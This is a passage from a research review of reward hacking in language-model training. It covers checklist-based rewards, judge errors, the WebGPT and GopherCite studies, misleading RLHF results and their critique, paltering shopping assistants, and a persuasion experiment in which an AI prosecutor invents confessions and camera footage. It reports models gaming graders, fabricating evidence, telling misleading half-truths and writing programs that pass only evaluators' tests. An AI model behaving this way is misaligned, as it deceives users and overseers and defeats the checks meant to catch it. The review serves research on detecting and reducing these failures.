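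Adding a judge for relevance creates a more direct incentive to slant answers, because if the judge even slightly prefers a tidy, positive answer, the precision term does not counteract that preference. If replacing an unfavourable trial with a favourable one raised the chance of winning Chen and colleagues' bonus from 50% to 60%, it would add 0.01 to the expected reward. At the trained optimum, that would raise the odds of the slanted version by only 28% with β at 0.04, as in Pham and colleagues' main experiments, but about 22,000-fold with β at 0.001, the value that Chen, Asai and colleagues used for Qwen3-8B. A slant too small to notice under a strong KL penalty could therefore dominate under a weak one, at least if training came near the optimum.

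Researchers could detect such a slant by training a model on ordinary questions and testing it throughout training on questions where the evidence is mixed and fully known. They would count the favourable and unfavourable results that each answer reports. Preventing the slant would require a reward that specifies what a complete answer contains. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes a step toward this by preparing a checklist of facts for each question before training begins.

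## Training on checklists of criteria

Developers already train models on such checklists, especially for open questions in medicine and science. Before training, an expert or a language model lists what a good answer to each prompt should contain and gives each criterion a weight. A judge model then marks every criterion as met or unmet. Researchers call the list a rubric, and Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, calculate the reward as

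(weight of desirable criteria met + weight of undesirable criteria avoided) / total weight

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) distinguishes these prompt-specific lists from fixed principles that apply to every prompt and from lists that change as the policy changes.

Like claim decomposition, a checklist replaces one overall verdict with many small yes-or-no checks, which should leave less room for a charming tone to raise the score. But a claim checker tests whether each statement in the answer is true, which mostly measures precision, whereas a checklist judge looks for each listed item in the answer, which mostly measures recall.

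Suppose the checklist for the migraine question gives 5 points for reporting that the three large trials found no difference from placebo, 3 for reporting what the two small trials found, and 2 for advising the patient to talk to a doctor. If the judges make no errors, the answers from the first section score as follows.

| Answer | Claim-by-claim score (F1) | Checklist score |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1.00 | 0.80 |
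| One-sided | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| One-sided, plus three true facts about the plant | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Invented statistic | 0.91 | 0.80 |

The checklist penalizes selective truth, and botany no longer hides it. It misses the invented clinic figure completely, because nothing on the list concerns it. It also works only if whoever writes the list knows about the large trials. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in training rewards, cites a comparison in which checklists written without reference answers produced a policy that scored 32.0 on HealthBench, against 35.9 for one trained on checklists written with them. (HealthBench is a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians.)

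Checklist training tests whether splitting a judgment into parts protects it under strong optimization. It does not test style-neutral rating, because the judge normally sees the answer with all its formatting, and criteria about style and communication carried 11.3% of the weight in the checklists that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed.

### Errors by the judge

Mahmoud and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts. They trained it once in each field with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers against the same checklists but did not influence training. Any gap between the judge's scores and the panel's therefore came from differences in how they applied the checklists.

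Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the last check and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel models rejected.

| Training judge | Field | Agreement with the panel before training | New credits that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
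| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge in medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the training judge's score kept rising. HealthBench scores peaked at step 200, after which the policy lost a quarter of its gain. With the strong judge, it kept nearly all of it. Using a larger policy didn't help, as the rejected share still rose by about 25 points with 14 or 32 billion parameters.

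Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about 10% of medical criteria. The share of wrong credits is much higher among new credits, partly because training favours whatever the judge credits, including errors. But some verdicts also flip by chance between checks, and wrong credits are probably overrepresented among those flips. The rise from 39% to 65% is therefore better evidence of exploitation than either figure alone.

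Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort 53,447 cases of wrongly given credit by cause. In 36% of cases, the judge accepted part of a criterion as the whole. In 35%, it credited something that the answer left unstated or unsupported, and in 29% it accepted a related point, or just the right topic, in place of the exact claim. A judge that makes these errors might accept "results have been mixed" as a report of the three large migraine trials, so a one-sided answer could earn most of the points by including that vague phrase. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions.

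The panel's members are also models and can make mistakes. On a separate set of answers that human experts had graded, they scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on a measure of agreement with the experts. The strong judge scored about the same, just over 80, and the weak judge scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. So where the panel overruled the strong judge, it isn't clear which was right, and some of the 15–21% may be the panel's mistakes.

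### Gaps in the checklist

Even a judge that applies every criterion correctly can reward a worse answer. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the base model and from the medical policy trained with the strong judge. Judging by the checklist, the panel models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without the checklist, they preferred the base model on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

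| Quality | Base model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Completeness rose by 1.07 points and factual correctness fell by 0.85, while the answers nearly tripled in length. This may be because presence criteria, which reward including something, carried 90.2% of the checklists' weight, while absence criteria, which penalize errors or unwanted content, carried 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers, which a model can add to almost any answer, had the largest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

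It is much easier to list what an answer should contain than every way it can mislead. An author who knows the five trials relevant to the migraine question can list them in a minute. But an answer could mislead by leaving the large trials until last, inventing a clinic, presenting a mouse study as a study of patients, or describing two fewer migraine days a month as a cure. The author would have to foresee each of these before the policy produced it. A catch-all criterion such as "contains nothing misleading" would cover them, but to apply it the judge must assess every sentence and the impression they leave together, which brings back the overall verdict that developers had hoped to avoid.

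*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measures the resulting incentive by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how a standard checklist reward changed. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points. Recommending a needless high-risk test raised it by 0.3, and deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9. Paraphrasing alone moved the score by about one point, so neither harmful edit had a meaningful effect on the reward.

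Mahmoud and colleagues call their evidence about the cause correlational. When a policy met more presence criteria on a given prompt, its answer tended to contain more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20), but the share of claims that were incorrect hardly changed. A longer answer can therefore contain more false claims with the same factual precision, and a claim-by-claim score would show little damage.

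The preference for the base model also depends on the judges' instructions, which based the factual rating on the number of false claims rather than the proportion, and required a long list with several errors to be rated below a shorter accurate answer. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but it means that part of the decline is due to length. No human experts repeated this comparison, and each setting had only one training run. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a similar comparison in which two judge models agreed in medicine but not in science. In medicine, both preferred the untrained policy, in 66% and 94% of pairs. In science, one preferred it in 1% of pairs and the other in 90%.

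The failure is in the content, since a faithful rewrite would keep the extra claims and the errors among them. It is hardly persuasion, though, because judges who read the whole answer gave it lower scores. *Checking the Checkers* cites a more worrying experiment, in which policies trained against judges that reason before scoring also got undeserved high scores from the stronger judge used for evaluation. The policies won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative writing benchmark.

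### Making judges harder to exploit

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in a judge to find out how quickly a policy discovers them. They added a bonus of 0.5 to the judge's score whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as particular words, a blessing, praise for itself or a certain format. They also recorded the score without the bonus, so they could see when the two scores diverged.

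Training a 4-billion-parameter model on two datasets gave eight combinations, and the policy exploited the bonus in six. Exploitation began at step 68 for blessings in medical answers and at steps 460 and 478 for self-praise. It tended to begin earlier when, at the start of training, the feature was more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones. Rewarding self-praise lowered the HealthBench score from 42.8 before training to 36.1, while training without a planted bias raised it to 47.4.

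Wang and colleagues offer no repair, but they built a monitoring agent that reads training logs without seeing how the reward was calculated. It detected all six cases, and its best version usually did so within about 15 steps of the reference onset. A strict rewriter would probably have removed most of the planted features. The same set-up could also test persuasion through content. For example, researchers could give the bonus to any answer with a precise percentage and measure how soon the policy began to invent such figures. Precise figures are probably more common in good answers than in bad ones, so if the pattern found here holds, a policy might learn to exploit the bonus early.

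Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, try to keep the policy from settling on any one shortcut. At each training step they ignore a random share of the criteria, using the same selection for every answer to a given prompt. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the policies on other benchmarks. These are its average scores late in training, between steps 400 and 600:

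| Policy size | Medicine: none dropped | 30% | 50% | Science: none dropped | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

At these two rates, dropout raised the late average in 11 of 12 cases and left it level in the other, though dropping 60% of the criteria lowered the largest policy's medical score by half a point. Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. The largest policy's science score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. Its peak without dropout was 67.5, ten points above the late average with dropout, so a developer who could recognize the peak would do better to stop training there.

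Mahmoud and colleagues propose a way to recognize it without a panel. They have the policy answer with the checklist in view, then measure how much less probable those answers are under the policy when the checklist is hidden. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to give such answers without the checklist. This measure tracked the panel's score closely in all four main runs (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and its best point always came within 100 steps of the panel's.

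Dropout can fail when several criteria reward nearly the same thing. If three criteria all reward a clear structure and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria as a group, which improved the results further at every model size. Giving more weight to the criteria on which answers differed most lowered the largest policy's late medical score to 27.0, below the score from ordinary training.

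Dropout should help less with gaps in the checklist, because ignoring some criteria at random cannot add a missing one. Yang and colleagues show that, before GRPO rescales the rewards, dropout leaves the average direction of the training signal unchanged and only adds noise, which is greatest where an answer's advantage depends on a single criterion. The evaluation scores also came from checklists, so they would not reflect a harmful claim that no criterion mentioned.

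### Changing what the checklist rewards

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes much of the problem to summing the criteria, because a policy can make up for missing the one important point by meeting easy criteria. When told "My baby has a fever", a policy trained on summed criteria wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. One was that the answer should not bury the referral in verbose text. This failure is close to the misleading order described in the first section, and it arose without any reward for misleading anyone.

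Training on summed criteria raised the policy's score on ordinary HealthBench criteria from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate, physician-agreed criteria that measured whether the answer got the main decision right. When the researchers grouped the same training criteria without rewording them, and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it, the score on the physician-agreed criteria recovered to 34.9. Cutting answers by 42% brought that score only to 27.1, so length alone doesn't explain the fall. The full method also rewrites each group as a single description and adds a condition that cancels its credit, such as delaying urgent care. It reached 36.8, still far below the untrained model's 54.1. In writing tasks, however, training on summed criteria improved the corresponding score, and the researchers don't know why.

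A developer can also rewrite the checklist as the policy finds loopholes in it. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) derives new criteria by comparing answers during training. This method beat fixed human-written checklists on an evaluation set that contained none of the new criteria. *CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares the policy's highest-scoring answer with a reference answer from GPT-4.1. If the policy seems to have exploited a criterion, a judge rewrites it or adds a prohibition, and breaking a prohibition sets the whole reward to zero. For example, when a prompt asked for a sports broadcast script, the policy earned credit for "a script" by writing Python code, so the new criterion ruled out programming scripts.

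Li, Song and colleagues measured how often each policy's answers beat GPT-4.1's over 300 training steps. With a fixed checklist, the win rate peaked around step 100 and then declined. Adding two generic negative criteria at the start delayed the decline until about step 220. Only the full method was still improving at the end, when it won 47% of comparisons. Human reviewers agreed with 99.1% of the judge's decisions about exploitation when the judge had a reference answer, and 67.1% when it didn't. A one-sided reference answer would presumably do little to help the judge detect that a policy is one-sided.

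In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) keep the checklist unchanged and add a precision term to the reward. Precision is the share of an answer's sentences that are both factually correct and necessary. A sentence is necessary if it contributes enough to at least one criterion on the checklist. Sentences that address the same criterion share its credit, so repeating a point adds little. The reward combines precision with the ordinary checklist score the way F1 combines precision and recall.

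They trained the same model as Mahmoud and colleagues on the same medical prompts. The win rate against the base model rose from 10.6% with the ordinary reward to 68.0% with theirs, and from 22.1% to 74.1% on HealthBench, while the answers covered about as much of the checklist. Their method also gave higher precision than adding generic criteria for necessity and correctness, or giving more weight to the negative criteria already on the list. The main comparison used Mahmoud and colleagues' instructions to judges, which favour short answers, but judges given other instructions also found an improvement over the base model.

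For the migraine question, with equal weight on both terms, the neutral answer would score 0.89, the one-sided answer 0.46, and the one-sided answer with botany 0.34. The answer with the clinic's 68% would score 0.82, even if the judge could not check the figure, because the sentence containing it addresses nothing on the list.

That protection disappears if the list requires details that a policy can invent. In one of Li, Song and colleagues' examples, the policy had answered a question about music and plant growth in generalities, and the judge tightened the criterion to require "at least two named studies or experiments". The change makes sense, but it also rewards a policy for naming studies whether or not they exist. Under Ryu and colleagues' reward, an invented study could then count as necessary, and only the judge's check for factual correctness could prevent it from being rewarded.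 *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) found a related weakness in lists written by eleven generators. In 8–26% of its test cases, the list scored an answer that went beyond the evidence higher than an honest one.

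## Training for approval or persuasion without neutral rating

The policies trained on checklists earned higher scores, but judges who read the answers without the checklist often preferred the untrained model's. Other experiments reward a policy for winning a reader's approval, or for changing a reader's mind, and leave its style alone. They test neither protocol, but they give an idea of what a policy can learn. A policy in such an experiment could earn its reward with bold type and a confident tone. If it learns to mislead through its choice of facts anyway, removing style from the rating is unlikely to stop it. (A policy that did not learn this would prove less, because style may simply have been easier.)

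### Models that choose their own citations

The concern goes back to some of the first language models trained to cite web pages. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to search the web, collect quotations and write an answer that cites them. Raters compared two answers to the same question without having to research it themselves. They judged only whether each claim was common knowledge or supported by a reliable reference, which is easier than judging whether it is true and leads to less disagreement.

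This was an early form of claim-by-claim rating. Raters labeled claims with their level of support and relevance, then weighed everything in an overall comparison. But training used only the overall comparison, so the claim labels affected the policy only through it. Nakano and colleagues also tried having the reward model predict some of the other ratings, but this did not significantly improve its accuracy.

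The WebGPT paper warns that its training procedure "incentivizes models to cherry-pick references that they expect labelers to find convincing", even when those references do not fairly represent the evidence. The "early signs" it reports are weaker than this warning. WebGPT usually accepted a question's assumptions and seemed to be influenced by its stance, which is closer to agreeing with the user than to selecting evidence. This behavior may also predate the ratings, since WebGPT inherited biases from GPT-3 that affect how it searches. The optimization was also fairly light, as the largest model used the highest-scoring of 64 answers, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 3.2.

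GopherCite, a DeepMind model from a few months later, answers with a claim and a word-for-word quotation from a web page. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz et al., 2022) warns more cautiously that quoting evidence "does not rule out" cherry-picking, without saying that training rewards it. The paper's example also fits the migraine extract: a cited study may seem convincing to someone who doesn't know that several others failed to replicate it. GopherCite's reward model was in the same position. To match what human users would see, it received only the quotation the policy had chosen, without the rest of the page.

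Menick and colleagues also measured how far support can differ from truth. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported but only 22.2% truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the model answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Part of the problem is that few web pages deny this, so a model that must quote a source has trouble supporting the true answer. A claim checker that relies on web search has the same difficulty with facts that nobody writes down.

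Those answers were the best of 16 from a policy fine-tuned on examples, so they show little about strong optimization. In a separate test that hints at its effects, a policy trained by reinforcement learning answered questions that called for explanations, and raters found its answers less plausible when they were chosen from more candidates.

### Convincing arguments for wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the concern with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In their main task, a model read a question about a long passage, chose one of two answers and argued for it. They trained Llama-2-7B by reinforcement learning against two reward models, one fitted to people's judgments of similar arguments and the other to votes from Chatbot Arena. In a second task, another model wrote programs and earned its reward when they passed the two simplest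 tests for each problem. The researchers chose this reward because people in a pilot study had checked programs with simple tests of their own.

The evaluators had three minutes to check an argument against a passage of about 5,000 tokens, or ten minutes to check a program. They earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
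|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. The evaluators approved more outputs mainly because they accepted more wrong ones.

The trained model's arguments suggest how it misled evaluators. In some, it picked fragments of the passage that seemed to support the wrong answer, which caused trouble even for evaluators who checked them against the passage. In others, it invented evidence. In an argument about academic publishing, it gave statistics on the economic benefits of open access that Wen and colleagues identify as fabricated, and an evaluator cited them as a reason for agreeing. The model had also invented evidence before this training, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant.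 Its earlier arguments also sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which evaluators noticed.

A faithful rewrite would keep the selected fragments, the invented statistics and the more consistent reasoning. However, this part of the analysis describes examples without counting them, so it can't show how much of the rise in approval came from content and how much from better writing.

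Wrong programs from the trained model could fool evaluators by passing every test they wrote. In one case, the trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own, compared with 58.3% for the earlier version's program. It was also harder to read, so the evaluator had to rely on tests. This matters for claim checking because a policy that can predict what a checker will look at only needs to get those parts right. However, the reward in this case used two simple tests, which strongly encouraged such behaviour.

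### How much of the result survives

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports serious faults in that paper's question-answering experiment. The training code cut each passage off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average passage length. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86 to 88% of the items then lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model received only the question, the two answers and the argument, without any of the passage.

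So the policy usually could not determine the right answer, and the reward model could not detect it. In the toy model from the second section, this amounts to removing all variation in quality. If style is also removed, the whole KL budget of 8 goes into persuasion, which rises by 4.00 instead of 2.83. In Chandna and colleagues' rerun of the original code, the policy ended up choosing the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question, while its reward kept rising.

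They then corrected the experiment that used a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes. They switched to a newer model that could read long texts, gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, and had the policy give its reasons before its answer. Accuracy rose with the reward, from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment.

The missing text does not fully explain the reversal. When Chandna and colleagues restored the truncation but kept their other changes, accuracy was much lower than with the full passage, but accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. About 28% of the corrected policy's answers were still wrong, and because they did not repeat the human evaluation, nobody knows whether those answers had become more convincing.

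Wen and colleagues reply that the set-up is realistic because many training systems truncate long texts, and hiding the passage from the reward model imitates raters who have no time to read it. That is a fair description of some raters. But the paper had presented its findings as a product of standard practice, and it is not standard for a policy to answer questions about a text it can't see.

The human measurements are still valid for those particular policies, whose wrong answers people accepted more often after training. The programming result also holds for now, though the code truncated about 30% of the problem descriptions and nobody has retrained the model on complete ones. But these results no longer support the conclusion that a policy will learn to mislead when both it and the reward model it is trained against have access to the evidence.

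The faulty experiment is still somewhat relevant to style-neutral rating. A rater who sees only a rewritten answer about an obscure plant extract knows little more than the experiment's reward model did. The policy being rated will usually know more than the experiment's policy did, so it can earn approval honestly, though honesty won't always earn the most reward.

### Half-truths in a shop

In the experiment in *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the policy, a shopping assistant, did have the relevant facts. A customer asks it which of three products has a certain feature. The assistant has a list of each product's features, with some entries missing, while the customer sees only the prices. Liang and colleagues tested two small Llama models before and after training for immediate user satisfaction.

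Satisfaction improved, and more than 80% of responses received the top rating. But the models also told customers far more often that the cheapest product had the feature they wanted. When the list showed that it didn't, the share of Llama-3-8B responses making this claim rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. When the list had no entry for the feature, the share rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The model's answers to questions about its own beliefs suggested that its beliefs about the products had not become much less accurate, but that it reported them less often.

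A claim checker with the product list would catch the first kind of statement, but the second kind is an unverifiable specific.

Liang and colleagues also had a language model, o3-mini, label each response for four kinds of misleading language: paltering (misleading with true statements), unverified claims (confident assertions without evidence), empty rhetoric (fluent language with no substance) and weasel words (vague qualifiers such as "many experts say"). They repeated the labeling on scenarios with 100 other assistant roles and on political questions. These are the increases they report after training:

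| Kind of language | Shopping | Other assistant roles | Political questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paltering | 57.8% | 7.9% | 4.1% |
| Unverified claims | 55.6% | 9.4% | 4.2% |
| Empty rhetoric | 39.8% | 9.4% | 6.1% |
| Weasel words | 26.8% | 9.9% | 9.8% |

In the shopping setting, the two kinds that depend most on content grew the most. Elsewhere the increases were much smaller and the order was different, with paltering growing least and weasel words most. The shopping result therefore shows that training for approval can produce a lot of paltering when the assistant knows something the customer doesn't, but not that the kinds that depend on content generally grow faster than those that depend on manner.

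The labels for paltering are also rough. In a check on 30 scenarios from the set with other roles, o3-mini agreed with the majority of human annotators 70% of the time on paltering and 90% of the time on unverified claims. The annotators barely agreed with one another about paltering (0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). This may be partly because they saw only the conversation, not the facts given privately to the assistant. Style-neutral raters would have the same trouble judging paltering.

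Liang and colleagues also estimated how much each kind of language lowered the value customers got from their purchases, holding the other three constant. After training, the loss associated with paltering grew from 0.49 to 0.89, while the loss from unverified claims stayed about the same (0.58 before, 0.53 after). Neither empty rhetoric nor weasel words did measurable harm after training, so a protocol that removed only those two would have left the harmful language in place.

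In one example, a customer needs a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter and asks for the cheapest. Before training, the model correctly named the two suitable cleaners and recommended the cheaper one, at $302. After training, it recommended a third, at $268, as the cheapest that "may meet your requirement", and did not mention that its information did not specify the filter type. The strict rewriting rules described in the first section ban words like "may", so they would turn this evasive sentence into the flat claim that the $268 cleaner meets the requirement, which reads better but misleads the customer more.

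### Inventing evidence for a juror

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,221 criminal trials heard at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. Each trial has a fixed list of evidence, which makes invented facts easy to count. A small Qwen model plays the prosecutor and argues for conviction over three rounds. A larger Qwen model plays the juror and gives a probability of guilt after each round. The prosecutor's reward is almost entirely the rise in that probability.

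With a stubborn juror who starts at 10%, 100 steps of GRPO increased the average rise from 0.49 to 0.86, out of a possible 0.90, for a prosecutor with 4 billion parameters, and from 0.37 to 0.86 for one with 8 billion. Invented claims went from about one per game to more than six, even though the prosecutor was instructed to be honest about what it presented. In the human experiments described earlier, selecting replies for persuasion lowered accuracy by only a couple of points, but that selection was much lighter.

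In one case, two men were accused of stealing a sailor's clothes. The trained prosecutor produced a handwritten confession and footage from a pub's surveillance camera. Neither was on the list.

The count covers only specific, checkable facts that appear nowhere in the evidence, such as a named person, an object, a document, a date or a number. The invented clinic's 68% is the same kind of detail. A language model could find these facts reliably because the list of evidence was complete, so anything missing from it was invented. An answer about migraine has no complete list to check against. In a check of 30 games, human annotators agreed with 95% of the model's verdicts across all the tactics it looked for, though none of those games came from the policies trained on persuasion alone.

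The juror's instructions made inventing evidence especially effective. The juror was told that the prosecutor might reveal only part of the evidence but that whatever it revealed "is always true", and so had reason to suspect omissions but not inventions. Claim-by-claim rating does the reverse, because it can catch false statements but doesn't check what an answer leaves out. A policy trained against a claim checker might therefore learn to omit evidence instead of inventing it, but Wei and colleagues did not test that.

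Players could win with or without misleading the juror, and the reward did not depend on which tactics they used. In 8,800 games played with various instructions, the tactics most strongly associated with a high final probability included distorting evidence, inventing it and dictating what the juror should believe, but also logical argument and anchoring (establishing an early point of reference).

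Later versions of the models were worse than earlier ones at recognizing their own inventions as false, which may be part of the problem. But when Wei and colleagues trained the prosecutor to recognize them almost perfectly, it used about as many forbidden tactics as before. Explaining the rules didn't help for long either. One prosecutor wrote in its reasoning that it would make no false claims, then quoted at length from a nonexistent letter.

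### Penalizing the tactics

Penalties worked better. Wei and colleagues listed 11 misaligned tactics, had a language model look for them in each game, and subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each one it found. Four of the tactics are distortive, including invention and misrepresentation, and seven are coercive, including threats, posing as an authority and dictating what the juror should believe. After 200 steps, the average number of misaligned tactics per game had fallen by 56.7% for the smaller prosecutor and 55.3% for the larger one. Fine-tuning the prosecutor beforehand on honest arguments by GPT-5.4-mini increased the reductions to 72.1% and 60.5%.

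Prosecutors trained with penalties were also less persuasive than those trained without them. Without the fine-tuning, training with penalties improved their effect on the juror by only 27.3% and 26.0%, compared with about 76% and 132% when persuasion was the only goal.

Most of the reduction was in coercive tactics, while distortive ones were harder to remove. This is only weak evidence that content is harder to police than manner, because some coercive tactics, such as misstating the burden of proof, are claims about content.

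The form of the penalty may also explain some of the difference. Each tactic that appears in a game incurs a flat penalty of 0.3, however often it is used, so a prosecutor who invents six facts loses no more than one who invents a single fact. Suppose the true evidence would bring the juror to 45% and an invented confession would bring the juror to 90%. The confession adds 0.45 to the reward and the penalty subtracts 0.30, so the prosecutor still gains 0.15. Telling the juror outright to be 90% certain incurs the same penalty, so it would have to add more than 0.30 by itself to be worthwhile. A penalty for each invented fact might have reduced distortion much further.

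Still, the inference has some support, because distortion persisted more than coercion even though the checker had the complete list of evidence and both carried the same penalty. Coercive phrases like "I urge you to update your belief" are easy to drop without changing the argument, whereas dropping an invented confession would remove the argument itself. Distortion should also be harder to find without a fixed list of evidence, which would widen the difference.

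Selective truth is not among the 11 tactics. The prosecutor's task is to reveal evidence strategically, and Wei and colleagues classify framing as legitimate, which is reasonable in a courtroom where the defence can answer. The experiment therefore cannot show whether penalizing inventions makes a policy more selective, though their example of a penalized prosecutor is suggestive. In the same stolen-clothes case, it argued from the listed evidence, without the confession or the camera. But in the two rounds they print, it never mentioned the testimony of one defendant's wife, who said she had put the bag on her own bed and did not know how it reached the room where the constable found the clothes. The juror's probability of guilt rose from 10% to 35% and then to 82%, enough to convict.
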